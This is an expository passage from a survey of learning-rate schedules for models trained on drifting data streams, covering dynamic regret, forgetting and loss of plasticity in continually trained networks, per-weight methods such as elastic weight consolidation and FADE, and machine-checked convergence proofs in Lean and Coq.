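For convex losses, a constant learning rate proportional to (V/T)^(1/3) achieves the best growth rate for dynamic regret. So does restarting ordinary gradient descent after every block of about (T/V)^(2/3) steps. For strongly convex losses, Besbes and colleagues restart a rate that decays as 1/t within each block, which comes within a logarithmic factor of the best rate. This amounts to periodic re-warming, since the operator can keep the weights and reset only the schedule. But in the one-weight model, the weight carried over from the previous block makes up only 1 per cent of the current weight after 99 steps, so the restarts that keep dynamic regret low also erase earlier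 learning that the new block does not contain.

Both methods need V in advance. In an example where the learner observes only noisy losses, tuning for a constant V when the true V grows as T^(1/4) raises the regret bound from order T^(3/4) to order T^(11/12), a tenfold increase over a million steps.

### When nobody knows the drift

An operator who cannot measure drift in advance can try to infer the right learning rate from the stream. In *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023) designed schedules that choose each rate using only past data. They found that the best schedules typically raise the rate when the distribution shifts. In one illustration, the best values for a model's two weights jump to a new point on a spiral every 100 steps. Of four constant rates between 0.003 and 0.1, the highest produces the most erratic path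 but the lowest regret, because it catches up fastest after each jump.

The one-weight model shows why the rate should rise. If the current expected squared error is v, one more step makes it (1 − η)²v + η²σ², which is smallest at

η = v/(v + σ²)

With no drift, this gives a rate that falls roughly as 1/t. After a jump, v is large and the rate should rise at once. v is unknown, but the average squared error of recent predictions is about v + σ², so subtracting an estimate of σ² from that average gives an estimate of v.

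Raising the learning rate when recent error rises works much better for jumps than for slow drift. If σ is 1 and the target jumps by 1, the average squared prediction error doubles, and with Gaussian noise about eight examples are enough to detect the rise. An excess of 0.019, the whole tracking error in the running example, takes about 22,000 examples to detect with the same confidence. A window of recent errors short enough to catch a jump quickly will therefore miss slow drift. Extra noise also raises the recent error, so a batch of bad labels makes the rule raise the rate just when the labels are least reliable.

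Sahu and colleagues suggest a related check for momentum that resets the stored average of past steps when that average has conflicted with new gradients for several steps in a row. They have not proved that the check helps.

Another approach is to run several learners at different rates and combine their predictions. Khodadadian uses rates of 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to about 1/T, which takes 21 learners for a million steps. After each prediction, the method multiplies each learner's share of the combined prediction by exp(−s/(8B²)), where s is the learner's squared distance from a fresh observation of the target and B bounds the size of the target and the observations. It then rescales the shares to add up to one. The total expected squared error exceeds that of the best single learner by at most 8B² times the logarithm of the number of learners, or about 24B² here, which is negligible when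 spread over a million steps.

The guarantee covers the total, so the combination can still respond slowly to a jump. Suppose the target stays still for 100,000 steps and then moves by 1. By then the slowest learner has a large lead, because the faster ones have been jittering around the right answer. The learner with a rate of 1/256 is about 200 points behind and, on average, needs roughly 300 steps after the jump to overtake the slowest. A single learner with a rate of ½ would have closed 97 per cent of the gap in five steps. Discounting old scores would speed up the switch, but someone would have to choose the discount rate.

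The method is also hard to apply to networks because it needs extra observations of the target that are right on average, and no measurement of a network's best weights has that property. An operator could instead score each copy by its loss on the next examples, but the theorem does not cover this, and running 21 copies of a large model would be expensive.

### Flat losses and absent cases

Most of these theorems assume strong convexity, and the weaker regret bounds still assume convexity. Neural networks have neither property. In many networks, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so there is no single best set of weights to measure distance from. Sahu and colleagues had this problem when they tested a small neural network, so they compared its predictions, rather than its weights, with the target's.

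Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt or Forget*, observe that few tracking guarantees exist without convexity, even for plain gradient descent. They study Adam, which combines momentum with a separate learning rate for each weight. Their result for general smooth losses bounds the average size of a rescaled gradient but not the tracking error. Fahrbach and colleagues likewise define regret for neural networks by the size of the gradient. A small gradient means the weights have nearly stopped improving, which can happen at a poor solution as well as a good one.

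The basic trade-off seems to carry over to non-convex problems. Sahu and colleagues compared Adam with plain gradient descent on three small ones, including a neural network that learns to imitate another whose weights drift. Gradient descent did better when drift was high and noise was low, and Adam did better when drift was low and noise was high. The formula for the best learning rate has no such support, because it depends on μ, which may be zero in a real network.

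Even a network that tracked the target w*ₜ perfectly would forget, because w*ₜ depends only on the data arriving at step t. At a constant learning rate η, the network forgets cases that no longer appear in the data over roughly 1/η steps, a result that also has a proof checked in Lean.

In the three-weight model, satisfying the strong convexity assumption makes forgetting worse. Once A has left the stream, the loss on B is flat in two directions, so it is not strongly convex, and the model's output for A stops falling at 0.25. The standard way to make the loss strongly convex is to add a small penalty on the size of the weights. With a penalty of 0.001 times half the sum of their squares, the loss has a single minimum very close to (0, −0.5, −0.5). At a learning rate of 0.0126, the weights cover half the remaining distance to it about every 55,000 steps. When they reach it, the tracking error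 is zero, but the model's output for A is −0.5 and the correct answer is still 1.

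## Schedules and weight-by-weight rates in large networks

Most large language models finish their original training with the learning rate lowered to a small fraction of its peak, often a tenth. Anyone who trains such a model further has to choose a new rate, and the three-weight model suggests that the sum of the rates limits both how much the network learns and how much it forgets. Some researchers have tried to improve this tradeoff by changing the schedule for the whole network, others by treating each weight differently.

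### Resuming after annealing

A simple way to limit forgetting is to lower the learning rate further whenever new data arrive. According to *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), the rate then eventually vanishes, so the paper instead studies re-warming, or raising the rate again, on a model with 410 million weights. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) studied re-warming at a much larger scale in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained models with 405 million and about 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection of text, while lowering the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They then continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or (with the smaller model only) on 200 billion tokens of German.

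Keeping the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵ caused the least forgetting, but that model also learned the least German. Raising the rate back to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and annealing again gave a clearly lower loss on both new datasets but caused much more forgetting. How quickly the rate rose made no lasting difference. The table gives the loss on the Pile for the re-warmed models. The replay share was 5 per cent for SlimPajama and 25 per cent for German.

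| Model and new data | Before | After | After, with replay | Trained on both from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million weights, SlimPajama | 2.17 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion weights, SlimPajama | 1.75 | 1.98 | 1.79 | 1.72 |
| 405 million weights, German | 2.17 | 3.56 | 2.33 | 2.26 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A rise of 0.27, as in the top row, cuts the typical probability by about a quarter, and the rise of 1.39 after German cuts it by three-quarters.

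Re-warming the learning rate causes part of the damage, even when the data doesn't change. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the smaller model and kept training it on the Pile, its loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1. When they trained it on SlimPajama with the same schedule, its loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.35. Doubling the peak learning rate increased these figures to 0.2 and 0.45. If the two effects add up, the change of data accounts for about 0.25 of the rise in the SlimPajama runs at both learning rates, and re-warming accounts for the rest.

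The inequality for strongly convex losses predicts a jump like this, because the loss from gradient noise rises and falls with the learning rate. The next anneal should remove that loss, but it will not remove loss caused by interference. An operator who tests old cases just after re-warming will therefore overestimate the lasting harm. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that even the models that stayed on the Pile recovered slowly.

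### Schedules with no fixed end

The usual schedule follows a cosine curve from the peak rate down to the floor, so the developer must decide in advance when training will stop. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a schedule that can run indefinitely. After an initial warm-up, the rate comes down to a moderate value η_c and stays there. When the operator wants to release a model, the training program copies the weights and anneals only the copy. At step k of an anneal lasting T steps, the rate is

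η = η_c (η_min/η_c)^(k/T)

Training on new data resumes from the copy that was never annealed, so the learning rate needs no re-warming. On three successive portions of SlimPajama, this schedule performed about as well as repeated cosine curves. But all three portions had the same mix of text, so the experiment did not test what happens when the data change. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which resumed from an unannealed checkpoint to train a coding model on another 6 trillion tokens. With 30 per cent replay, the model kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

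*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tested the idea on changing data. A model with 570 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens of English web text and then 100 billion tokens of code. Its average score on seven English benchmarks was 38.6 per cent with a repeated cosine schedule, 40.1 with a constant learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 39.3 with 2 × 10⁻⁴. Compared with the cosine schedule, the model was slightly worse at predicting code with the lower constant rate and about as good with the higher one.

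The gain at 1 × 10⁻⁴ may simply come from a lower average learning rate, since the cosine schedule ran between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ and averaged 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. But that can't explain the gain at 2 × 10⁻⁴ unless the final anneal took up about a third of the steps, so avoiding the re-warming probably helped a little. When half of each batch was replayed from the English text, the choice of schedule hardly mattered, and the three scores were 46.4, 46.4 and 46.8.

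Image models showed a similar pattern. One model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then on pictures of places, then on satellite images. A simple classifier built on its internal representations initially got about 60 per cent of ImageNet right. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 33.4 per cent under cosine schedules and 36.4 per cent under the open-ended schedule. Replaying 5 per cent of the old data raised these figures to 54.4 and 57.5 per cent, so replay added about 21 points and the open-ended schedule about three.

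Training can also do without the final anneal. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) keep the learning rate constant, or lower it roughly as 1/√t, and use a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. Averaging cancels much of the noise that annealing would remove. They trained models with 150 and 300 million weights and compared them at several checkpoints with separate runs whose cosine schedules were tuned to end at those points. In the hardest test, they fixed the settings early, after about 13 billion tokens for the smaller model. Up to eight times that length, its loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the tuned runs. The larger model beat its tuned runs at every later checkpoint, up to four times the length at which its settings were fixed.

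The averaging rule is itself a decaying learning rate. Its half-life is 4 per cent of the steps so far, which for large t means that the averaged weights v follow the training weights w by

v ← v + (17.3/t)(w − v)

The training copy keeps a high learning rate so it can still learn, while the averaged copy, which users would receive, has a rate proportional to 1/t. This doesn't protect a case that has stopped appearing in the data for long. If the training copy forgets something at step one million, the averaged copy will be halfway to forgetting it about 40,000 steps later. All the models were trained on a single dataset, so forgetting was not measured.

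Meterez and colleagues also prove, for linear regression with infinitely many weights, that a schedule can be close to optimal even if no one knows when training will end. Suppose the input directions are ranked by how much the inputs vary along them, with the variation along the k-th direction falling as k^(−a) and its share of the signal falling as k^(−b), where 1 < a < b ≤ 2a. Then, with averaging, the best learning rate falls as t^(−γ), where γ = 1 − a/b. Because γ is between 0 and ½, the rate should fall more slowly than 1/t even on unchanging data.

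### Predicting the loss from the schedule

A developer would like to know what a schedule will do before paying for the run. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, start from an observation that fits the three-weight model well: two runs whose learning rates have the same sum S tend to end with similar losses. Their formula is

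loss = L₀ + A·S^(−α) − (extra drop from annealing)

where L₀, A and α are constants fitted to the data. The last term adds up the effect of every reduction in the rate, and each reduction takes a while to have its full effect. After fitting the constants on at most three runs, the team could predict the loss curves of schedules they had not tried. They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. It held the rate constant and annealed late, much like the open-ended schedules, and beat the cosine curve in a real run with 400 million weights.

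That formula assumes that the data never change. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, add a term for a switch to new data:

rise in loss on old data = B(1 − (1 + ES)^(−β))

Here S includes only the learning rates since the switch, and B, E and β are constants fitted to the pair of datasets. The rise is proportional to S when S is small and levels off at B when S is large. In models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights, neither model size nor the length of earlier training affected this term.

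The output for A in the three-weight model follows almost the same rule, with an exponential in place of the power. Wang and colleagues also tried an exponential, but the power law fitted better. We would expect that if a large network forgets along many directions at very different speeds, because many exponentials added together can look like a power law.

Wang and colleagues also find that the loss moves towards that of a model trained on the new data from the start. The Robbins–Monro theorem implies this for a loss with a single minimum, and language models seem to behave the same way even though their loss is not of this kind. For a well-trained model facing a large enough change of data, they conclude that further training will never return the loss on the old data to its earlier value, unless replay adds old data to the training mix.

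An operator can use these formulas to choose S based on how much forgetting is acceptable. However, the formulas predict only the average loss on old text, so they can miss it when the network forgets a rare case.

### Holding back the important weights

A schedule slows every weight, including those that no old task needs. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), holds back only the important ones. When the network has learned task A, the training program stores its weights w* along with an importance Fᵢ for each. It then trains on task B with the loss

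L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The added penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer. The constant λ sets the stiffness overall. The measure of importance is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x, w*)/∂wᵢ)²]

where x is an input from task A and y is an output drawn at random from the network's own predictions. Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i would greatly alter the probabilities the network assigns. Statisticians know these numbers as the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Using the correct answers in place of the network's own predictions can ruin the estimate, because a network that fits every target exactly has no gradient there, and all its weights would appear unimportant.

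In the original example, the method meets both targets. Input A = (1, 1, 0) gives the three weights importances of 1, 1 and 0, so the third weight can change without penalty. Training on B = (0, 1, 1) with the penalty changes only that weight and leads to the weights (0.5, 0.5, −1.5). Without the penalty, A's output fell to 0.25.

If C = (0, 1, 0), again with target −1, replaces B, the weights (2, −1, 0) would satisfy both A and C, but the method doesn't find them. With λ = 1 it stops at (0.5, −0.25, 0), where A's output is 0.25 instead of 1 and C's is −0.25 instead of −1. Stiffer springs keep A's output closer to its target but leave C's further from its own, and looser springs do the reverse. A's output depends only on the sum of the first two weights, so one could rise as the other fell without changing that output, but separate springs resist both movements. Storing an importance for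 every pair of weights would fix this, but a network with a billion weights would need a table of 10¹⁸ entries.

A live stream has no natural moment at which to measure importance, and a case missing at that moment gets no protection. If the operator keeps adding penalties for new tasks, fewer weights remain free to move. The penalty also assumes that the old loss is bowl-shaped around w*, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the weights move away.

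Experiments with penalties of this kind have had mixed results. *Beyond Cosine Decay* tests Memory Aware Synapses, which estimates importance from how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output. Its average accuracy on a sequence of five small image tasks was 50.4 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for plain fine-tuning and 60.0 per cent for the open-ended schedule. This is only weak evidence against elastic weight consolidation, because the experiment used a single penalty strength and the team had adapted the penalty to training without labels. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a penalty with one strength per weight reduced forgetting on every dataset, and the models learned the new material about as well as they did without it.

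### A separate decay rate for each weight

Elastic weight consolidation fixes each weight's importance once. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, describe a method called FADE that keeps adjusting how long each weight remembers. It works through weight decay, which shrinks a weight slightly towards zero at every step. For a linear model the update is

wᵢ ← (1 − dᵢ)wᵢ + ηδxᵢ

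where δ is the target minus the output and dᵢ is the decay rate of weight i. The weight then remembers roughly its last 1/dᵢ steps. FADE keeps a running estimate gᵢ of how the weight would change if log dᵢ were slightly higher, and after each example it adds θδxᵢgᵢ to log dᵢ, where θ is a small constant. If more decay would have reduced the latest error, the decay rate goes up.

Sutton's 1992 rule, IDBD, learns a separate learning rate for each weight in a similar way. Ramesh and colleagues compared IDBD with FADE on a drifting target with 20 weights. Fifteen of the true weights were always zero, and every 20 steps one of the other five changed sign. The average squared error was 3.63 for plain gradient descent, 2.73 with a fixed decay rate, 1.65 with FADE, 1.49 with IDBD and 1.25 with FADE and IDBD together. FADE's decay rates settled at about 0.9 for the useless weights and 0.02 for the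 useful ones.

FADE follows drift well but is poor at retaining what it learned about cases that stop appearing. When input i is absent, xᵢ is zero, so the error no longer affects the weight or its decay rate, but the weight keeps decaying. At a rate of 0.02, it halves every 34 steps. Plain gradient descent and IDBD would both leave the weight unchanged. A recommender that used FADE for weights specific to Christmas songs would erase them early in January.

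Ramesh and colleagues derived FADE for linear models and applied it only to a network's final layer, which is linear. In a test where they repeatedly shuffled the labels of handwritten characters, the network averaged 80.7 per cent accuracy with FADE on the final layer alone, against 53.5 per cent with it on every layer. So FADE doesn't yet give a large network a good decay rate for each of its weights.

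### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + UV, where U has few columns and V has few rows, and trains only U and V. If W is 2,048 by 2,048 and the rank (the number of columns in U) is 8, U and V together have 32,768 weights, compared with 4.2 million in W. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* finds that forgetting increases with rank.

Freezing W doesn't prevent forgetting if one adapter has to learn task after task, because all the tasks share U and V. *GAIN* (2026) trained one adapter on eight domains of text in turn. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, training on one domain caused almost no forgetting, but after all eight the average forgetting, measured by perplexity (the exponential of the loss), was 10.2 per cent. At 10⁻³, forgetting was far greater. Training Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-weight model, on the first domain cut its perplexity there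 by 31 per cent, but after seven more domains its perplexity on the first was 44 per cent higher than the original model's. *GAIN* concludes that the cause is structural, not the choice of learning rate. One cautious setting isn't enough to establish that, but the result does show that updates can add up to substantial forgetting even when each seems harmless.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, studied models small enough to adapt on a laptop. They trained one rank-8 adapter to classify central-bank statements, then to answer school science questions, then to do arithmetic. Each task had 500 examples, which gave only about 30 weight updates, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks, with the starting values calculated from the changes they report.

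| Model | Before training | After statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Gemma ended up worse than it began. Its accuracy on the two earlier tasks fell by an average of 19 points from its level just after learning them, while Qwen's rose by 3. But some of the decline was not forgetting. Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic, perhaps because the training answers contained only the final number and the models stopped writing out their working.

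Paula and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far each model's predictions had moved from the original on a fixed set of reference questions. Across 18 checkpoints, larger shifts went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.68). The correlation was −0.85 when the tasks came in the order above, but only −0.29 in reverse order. A large shift could give an operator reason to investigate, but the measure is hardly reliable enough to trigger the rollback of an update automatically.

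### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also cause the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new tasks. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each to distinguish two categories of ImageNet photographs. According to the online essay *The Plasticity Crisis in Continual Deep Learning*, accuracy on each new task fell from about 89 per cent early on to about 77 per cent by the 2,000th, a level that a network with no hidden layers can match.

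One cause is that some units stop learning. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every example, the unit's output and gradient are both zero, so the weights feeding it stop changing. These dead units accumulate over many tasks. The weights can also become so alike that a training step can change the network's outputs in only a few independent ways.

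Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a small fraction of the least useful units. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so that it doesn't disturb the output. According to the essay, this kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. Penalising large weights slowed the decline in learning, while dropout and several kinds of normalisation failed to prevent it. Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting deep learning needs a random component that gradient descent does not supply.

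More recent results suggest that conclusion is too strong. Ramesh and colleagues' test with shuffled labels also ran for 2,000 tasks. The network saw one image at a time from 47 classes of handwritten characters, and the labels were reshuffled every 2,500 images. The table shows accuracy on each image before the network trained on it, averaged over the whole run.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
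|---|---|
| Adam | 11.9 |
| Plain gradient descent | 25.8 |
| Plain gradient descent, decay on all weights | 33.5 |
| Plain gradient descent, limits on weight size | 61.2 |
| Plain gradient descent, fixed decay on final layer only | 80.1 |
| Plain gradient descent with FADE on final layer | 80.7 |

A fixed decay rate on the final layer, with no random replacement, did nearly as well as FADE, but only when the rate was right. Accuracy ranged from 53.1 to 80.1 per cent across the four rates Ramesh and colleagues tried. The task also suits this remedy because the images never change, so the network can keep its internal patterns and only has to clear out old labels, whereas Dohare's network had to handle new kinds of photograph. They did not include continual backpropagation in the comparison.

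The essay describes another remedy, C-CHAIN (Tang and colleagues, 2025), which targets interference directly by penalising changes in the network's outputs for inputs outside the current batch. On four sets of control problems and games, it kept networks learning efficiently for longer than standard methods did. Loss of plasticity and forgetting may therefore share a cause, at least in reinforcement learning.

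### How a decaying rate hides the problem

A network with a learning rate of c/t takes longer to learn each new task, even if it has lost none of its capacity to learn. An operator who sees slow learning therefore can't tell whether the schedule or the network is responsible. Forgetting scores don't help, because a network whose weights barely change keeps its old responses in either case. The operator can test this by copying the network, raising the copy's learning rate again, and training it on a new task beside a freshly initialised network at the same rate. If the copy reaches lower accuracy than the new network, it has lost plasticity.

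Re-warming alone may not repair the damage. A dead unit has a gradient of zero, so a larger learning rate does not change its weights. The unit recovers only if changes in earlier layers happen to bring z above zero again. Large steps just after re-warming can also kill more units.

Annealing may make it harder for a model to learn from new data later. Wang and colleagues took models that had annealed to different degrees, re-warmed them all and trained them on new data. The less a model had annealed, the lower its final loss on the new data. They recommend that developers of open models publish an unannealed version for others to build on. The experiments changed the data only once, so they don't show whether the effect builds up over thousands of tasks.

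### Is forgetting curable?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, is among the most optimistic researchers in this area. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He and Javed also argue that an agent must keep revising its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent.

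The evidence for continual backpropagation mostly concerns learning new tasks rather than retaining old ones. Dohare's main results are accuracies on the newest task, and a network could score well on all of them after completely forgetting the first. The method may even speed up forgetting of cases that no longer appear in the data. It measures a unit's usefulness by a running average of its recent activity and the size of its outgoing weights. A unit that responds only to Christmas songs is inactive by July, so it would be among the first units replaced.

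Sutton's position makes more sense if the aim is to do well on whatever comes next, because an agent that relearns quickly then loses little by forgetting. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton had already shown that ranking methods by relearning speed can give a different order from ranking them by retained accuracy. Quick relearning helps less when the first mistake can do serious harm, as when a driving system is on its first icy road of the winter.

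Ramesh and colleagues came closer to testing both abilities at once. In a variant of their experiment, 24 of the 47 classes kept their labels while the other 23 continued to swap theirs. FADE averaged 84.1 per cent, compared with 73.5 for plain gradient descent. But images from the 24 stable classes appeared in every task, so the network never had to remember a class it had stopped seeing.

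## Computer-checked proofs about learning rules

Published convergence proofs are long, and some are wrong. Zhang (2025) gives examples from reinforcement learning in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*. A major result in a peer-reviewed 2012 paper was entirely wrong, according to the paper's own erratum, and the second edition of a standard textbook had to repair a major gap in the first. A proof assistant can rule out such mistakes, though it can miss others.

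### What the software checks

The user of a proof assistant writes definitions, a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then verifies that every step follows from the definitions and a few axioms. Here is a theorem in Lean about the one-weight update:

```
theorem error_shrinks (w y η : ℝ) :
    ((1 - η) * w + η * y) - y = (1 - η) * (w - y) := by ring
```

For any real weight w, target y and learning rate η, one update multiplies w − y by 1 − η. The command "by ring" makes Lean find the proof by ordinary algebra. A user can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", but Lean flags the theorem as unfinished, so projects usually report that their code contains no "sorry".

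The kernel does not check whether a theorem means what its user intended. The theorem above is true, but its name is misleading. With η = 3, the update multiplies the distance by −2, so the error doubles. Anyone who read only the name could believe something false and think Lean had verified it.

Assumptions can also hide the hard part of an argument. *Audit the Scaffold* (2026) describes its results about self-improving coding agents as machine-checked, but its Lean code assumes the statistical content as explicit hypotheses, and the paper's tables mark where. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because a theorem that requires η to be both below 0 and above 1 is true whatever its conclusion. Careful projects therefore include non-vacuity witnesses, which are concrete examples that satisfy all of a theorem's assumptions.

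For these reasons, a formal proof still needs an audit. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) used an AI model, GPT-6-Astra, to help translate its mathematics into Lean. A separate audit then compared the formal theorems with those in the paper and checked for unintended axioms.

A program may also behave differently from what a theorem predicts, because most theorems about learning rules use exact real numbers and computers round. Singh (2026), in *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge*, tested a standard method for regression on streaming data that updates the inverse of a matrix at every step. With a short memory, the method diverged in all 135 runs of the main experiment. In 90 of those runs, the cause was rounding error that made the matrix slightly asymmetric, which a proof about exact numbers would not have revealed.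 Restoring the matrix's symmetry after each step prevented divergence in all 90.

### Convergence to a fixed target

Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, used Coq to check a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky proved in 1956. It covers many rules with a decaying learning rate. A single number x changes by

xₙ₊₁ = Tₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) + Wₙ

where T is the intended move, which may depend on the whole history, and W is noise that averages zero whatever came before. There must be a fixed target x* such that

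|Tₙ − x*| ≤ max(αₙ, (1 + βₙ)|xₙ − x*| − γₙ)

Here γ is the guaranteed progress at each step, and its sum must be infinite. β allows occasional moves in the wrong direction, and its sum must be finite. α is the radius of a zone around the target where no progress is required, and it must shrink to zero. If the variances of the noise terms also have a finite sum, x converges to x* with probability 1.

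The one-weight model meets these conditions if its targets vary randomly around a fixed mean and the learning rate is 1/t. From the second step onwards, one can take α = 1/ln t, β = 0 and γ = 1/(t ln t). The γ terms add up to infinity, though extremely slowly, and the noise variances, σ²/t², have a finite sum. With a constant learning rate, the noise variances add up to infinity, so the theorem does not apply.

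Vajjha and colleagues explain how the Robbins–Monro theorem follows from Dvoretzky's. They also checked an extended version of Dvoretzky's theorem in which α, β and γ may be random, which suits rules that set the learning rate from past data. Both versions apply only to a single number, so they don't cover a model with even two weights.

Zhang used Lean to prove convergence for two learning rules with many weights and dependent samples. Linear temporal-difference learning estimates how much reward will follow each state of a process. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the update is

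w ← w + η(r + γx(s′)·w − x(s)·w)x(s)

where x(s) is a list of the state's features and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Q-learning instead keeps a table with a value for every action in every state. It moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

The samples come from a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Long runs of similar inputs are therefore allowed, unlike in the regression theorem of Shen, Zhang and Zhou. The chain must have finitely many states, be able to reach each from every other, and not return to them on a fixed cycle. The features must not duplicate one another, and in Q-learning the learner must choose its actions by a fixed policy. With a learning rate of

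ηₜ = 1/(t + 2)^ν, where ν is between 2/3 and 1,

linear temporal-difference learning converges with probability 1 to its one fixed point, and Q-learning converges to the optimal values. If the samples are independent, any rates that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions will do.

The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof. Zhang groups the steps into blocks long enough that the chain's state at the end of a block depends little on its state at the start. The remaining dependence is proportional to the learning rate η, and the proof requires it to be at most a constant times β², where β is now the sum of the rates in the block. If η is about t^(−ν), then β must be at least about t^(−ν/2). The squares of the block sums must also have a finite total, which, with blocks of this size, requires 3ν/2 > 1, or ν > 2/3. A proof on paper already covers ν = 1, but values between 1/2 and 2/3 need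 a different argument or an extension of this one.

The conditions on the chain are hard for a deployed network to meet. A case may be absent for a long time, but it must always be able to return, and the probabilities of moving between states must never change. Including the month in the state breaks the rule against fixed cycles, because December always returns after twelve months.

The claim that Lean has verified that Q-learning converges is also ambiguous, because it could refer to either of two versions of the algorithm. In the older version, each table entry has its own learning rate, which falls with the number of visits to that entry, and Dvoretzky's theorem gives a fairly easy proof of convergence. Zhang notes that practitioners rarely use this version, and formalized the common one, which has a single rate for the whole table.

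### Regret on any stream

Some guarantees need no assumption about how the stream arises. In online gradient descent, the learner chooses weights from a convex set, receives a loss function, takes a gradient step, and moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the set. Irving (2025), in *Regret bound for online gradient descent*, announced a Lean proof that its regret after T steps is at most

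(3/2)GD√T

where G bounds the length of the gradients and D is the diameter of the set. The losses must be convex, but an adversary may choose them.

Irving's announcement gives no learning rate. The usual textbook proof of this bound sets it to D/(G√t) and shows that the regret is at most

D²/(2η_T) + ½G²(η₁ + … + η_T)

The starting distance contributes ½GD√T and the gradient steps contribute at most GD√T. With G = D = 1, the average excess loss over a million steps is at most 0.0015.

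The guarantee is strong for such weak assumptions, but it covers only static regret. If the three-weight model trains only on B, the best fixed choice has to fit only B, so the model can have low regret while forgetting A.

### A forgetting window for a drifting target

Singh's paper, from November 2026, comes closest to a checked theory of slow adaptation, because its target moves. A linear model predicts y from x while the ideal weights drift at a constant speed. The learner reduces the importance of every past example by a factor of 1 − ω at each step, so it remembers about 1/ω examples. Instead of taking gradient steps, it solves directly for the best weights, with a pull towards a stored set of weights called the anchor. Along each independent direction i of the inputs, the solution is

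Wᵢ = (1 − sᵢ)ŵᵢ + sᵢGᵢ, where sᵢ = ρ/(μᵢ + ρ)

Here ŵ is the fit to recent data, G is the anchor, ρ sets how strongly the anchor pulls, and μᵢ measures how much the recent inputs vary in that direction. The solution is close to the fit in directions with plenty of data and keeps the anchor's value in directions missing from the data. Every few steps the anchor moves towards the current solution, fastest in the directions with the most data.

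If the anchor's pull is weak, the average excess error is about

R(ω) = cω/(2 − ω) + ν²/ω²

where c measures the noise, after allowing for the anchor, and ν now stands for the speed of the drift in units of prediction error. A large ω, like a high learning rate, reduces the lag but lets in more noise, and the best choice is close to

ω* = (4ν²/c)^(1/3)

This is the same cube-root law that Cutler and colleagues found for gradient descent. For a single unanchored weight with noise of 1 and drift of 0.001 per step, it gives a learning rate of 0.0159, or a memory of about 63 examples. Their formula gave 0.0126 because it uses an upper bound that counts the noise about twice.

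The Lean code contains 111 theorems and lemmas, with nine non-vacuity witnesses. It uses no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Among other results, it proves that the formula for W is correct, that the anchor settles into a steady lag behind the target, and that R has exactly one minimum. It also proves regret bounds for two online methods, including a version of online gradient descent with many weights.

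Most of the probability theory has not been checked in Lean. Lean confirms where the formula R is smallest, but an ordinary written argument connects that formula to a random stream, by replacing the random record of recent inputs with its expected value. With 128 weights and a memory of 20 examples, the formula's noise term can be off by up to 100 per cent. A correction from random-matrix theory agrees with simulations to within 5 per cent, but its convergence proof has not been checked in Lean either. Nor has the result for a target that wanders at random, where the best ω follows a square-root law instead.

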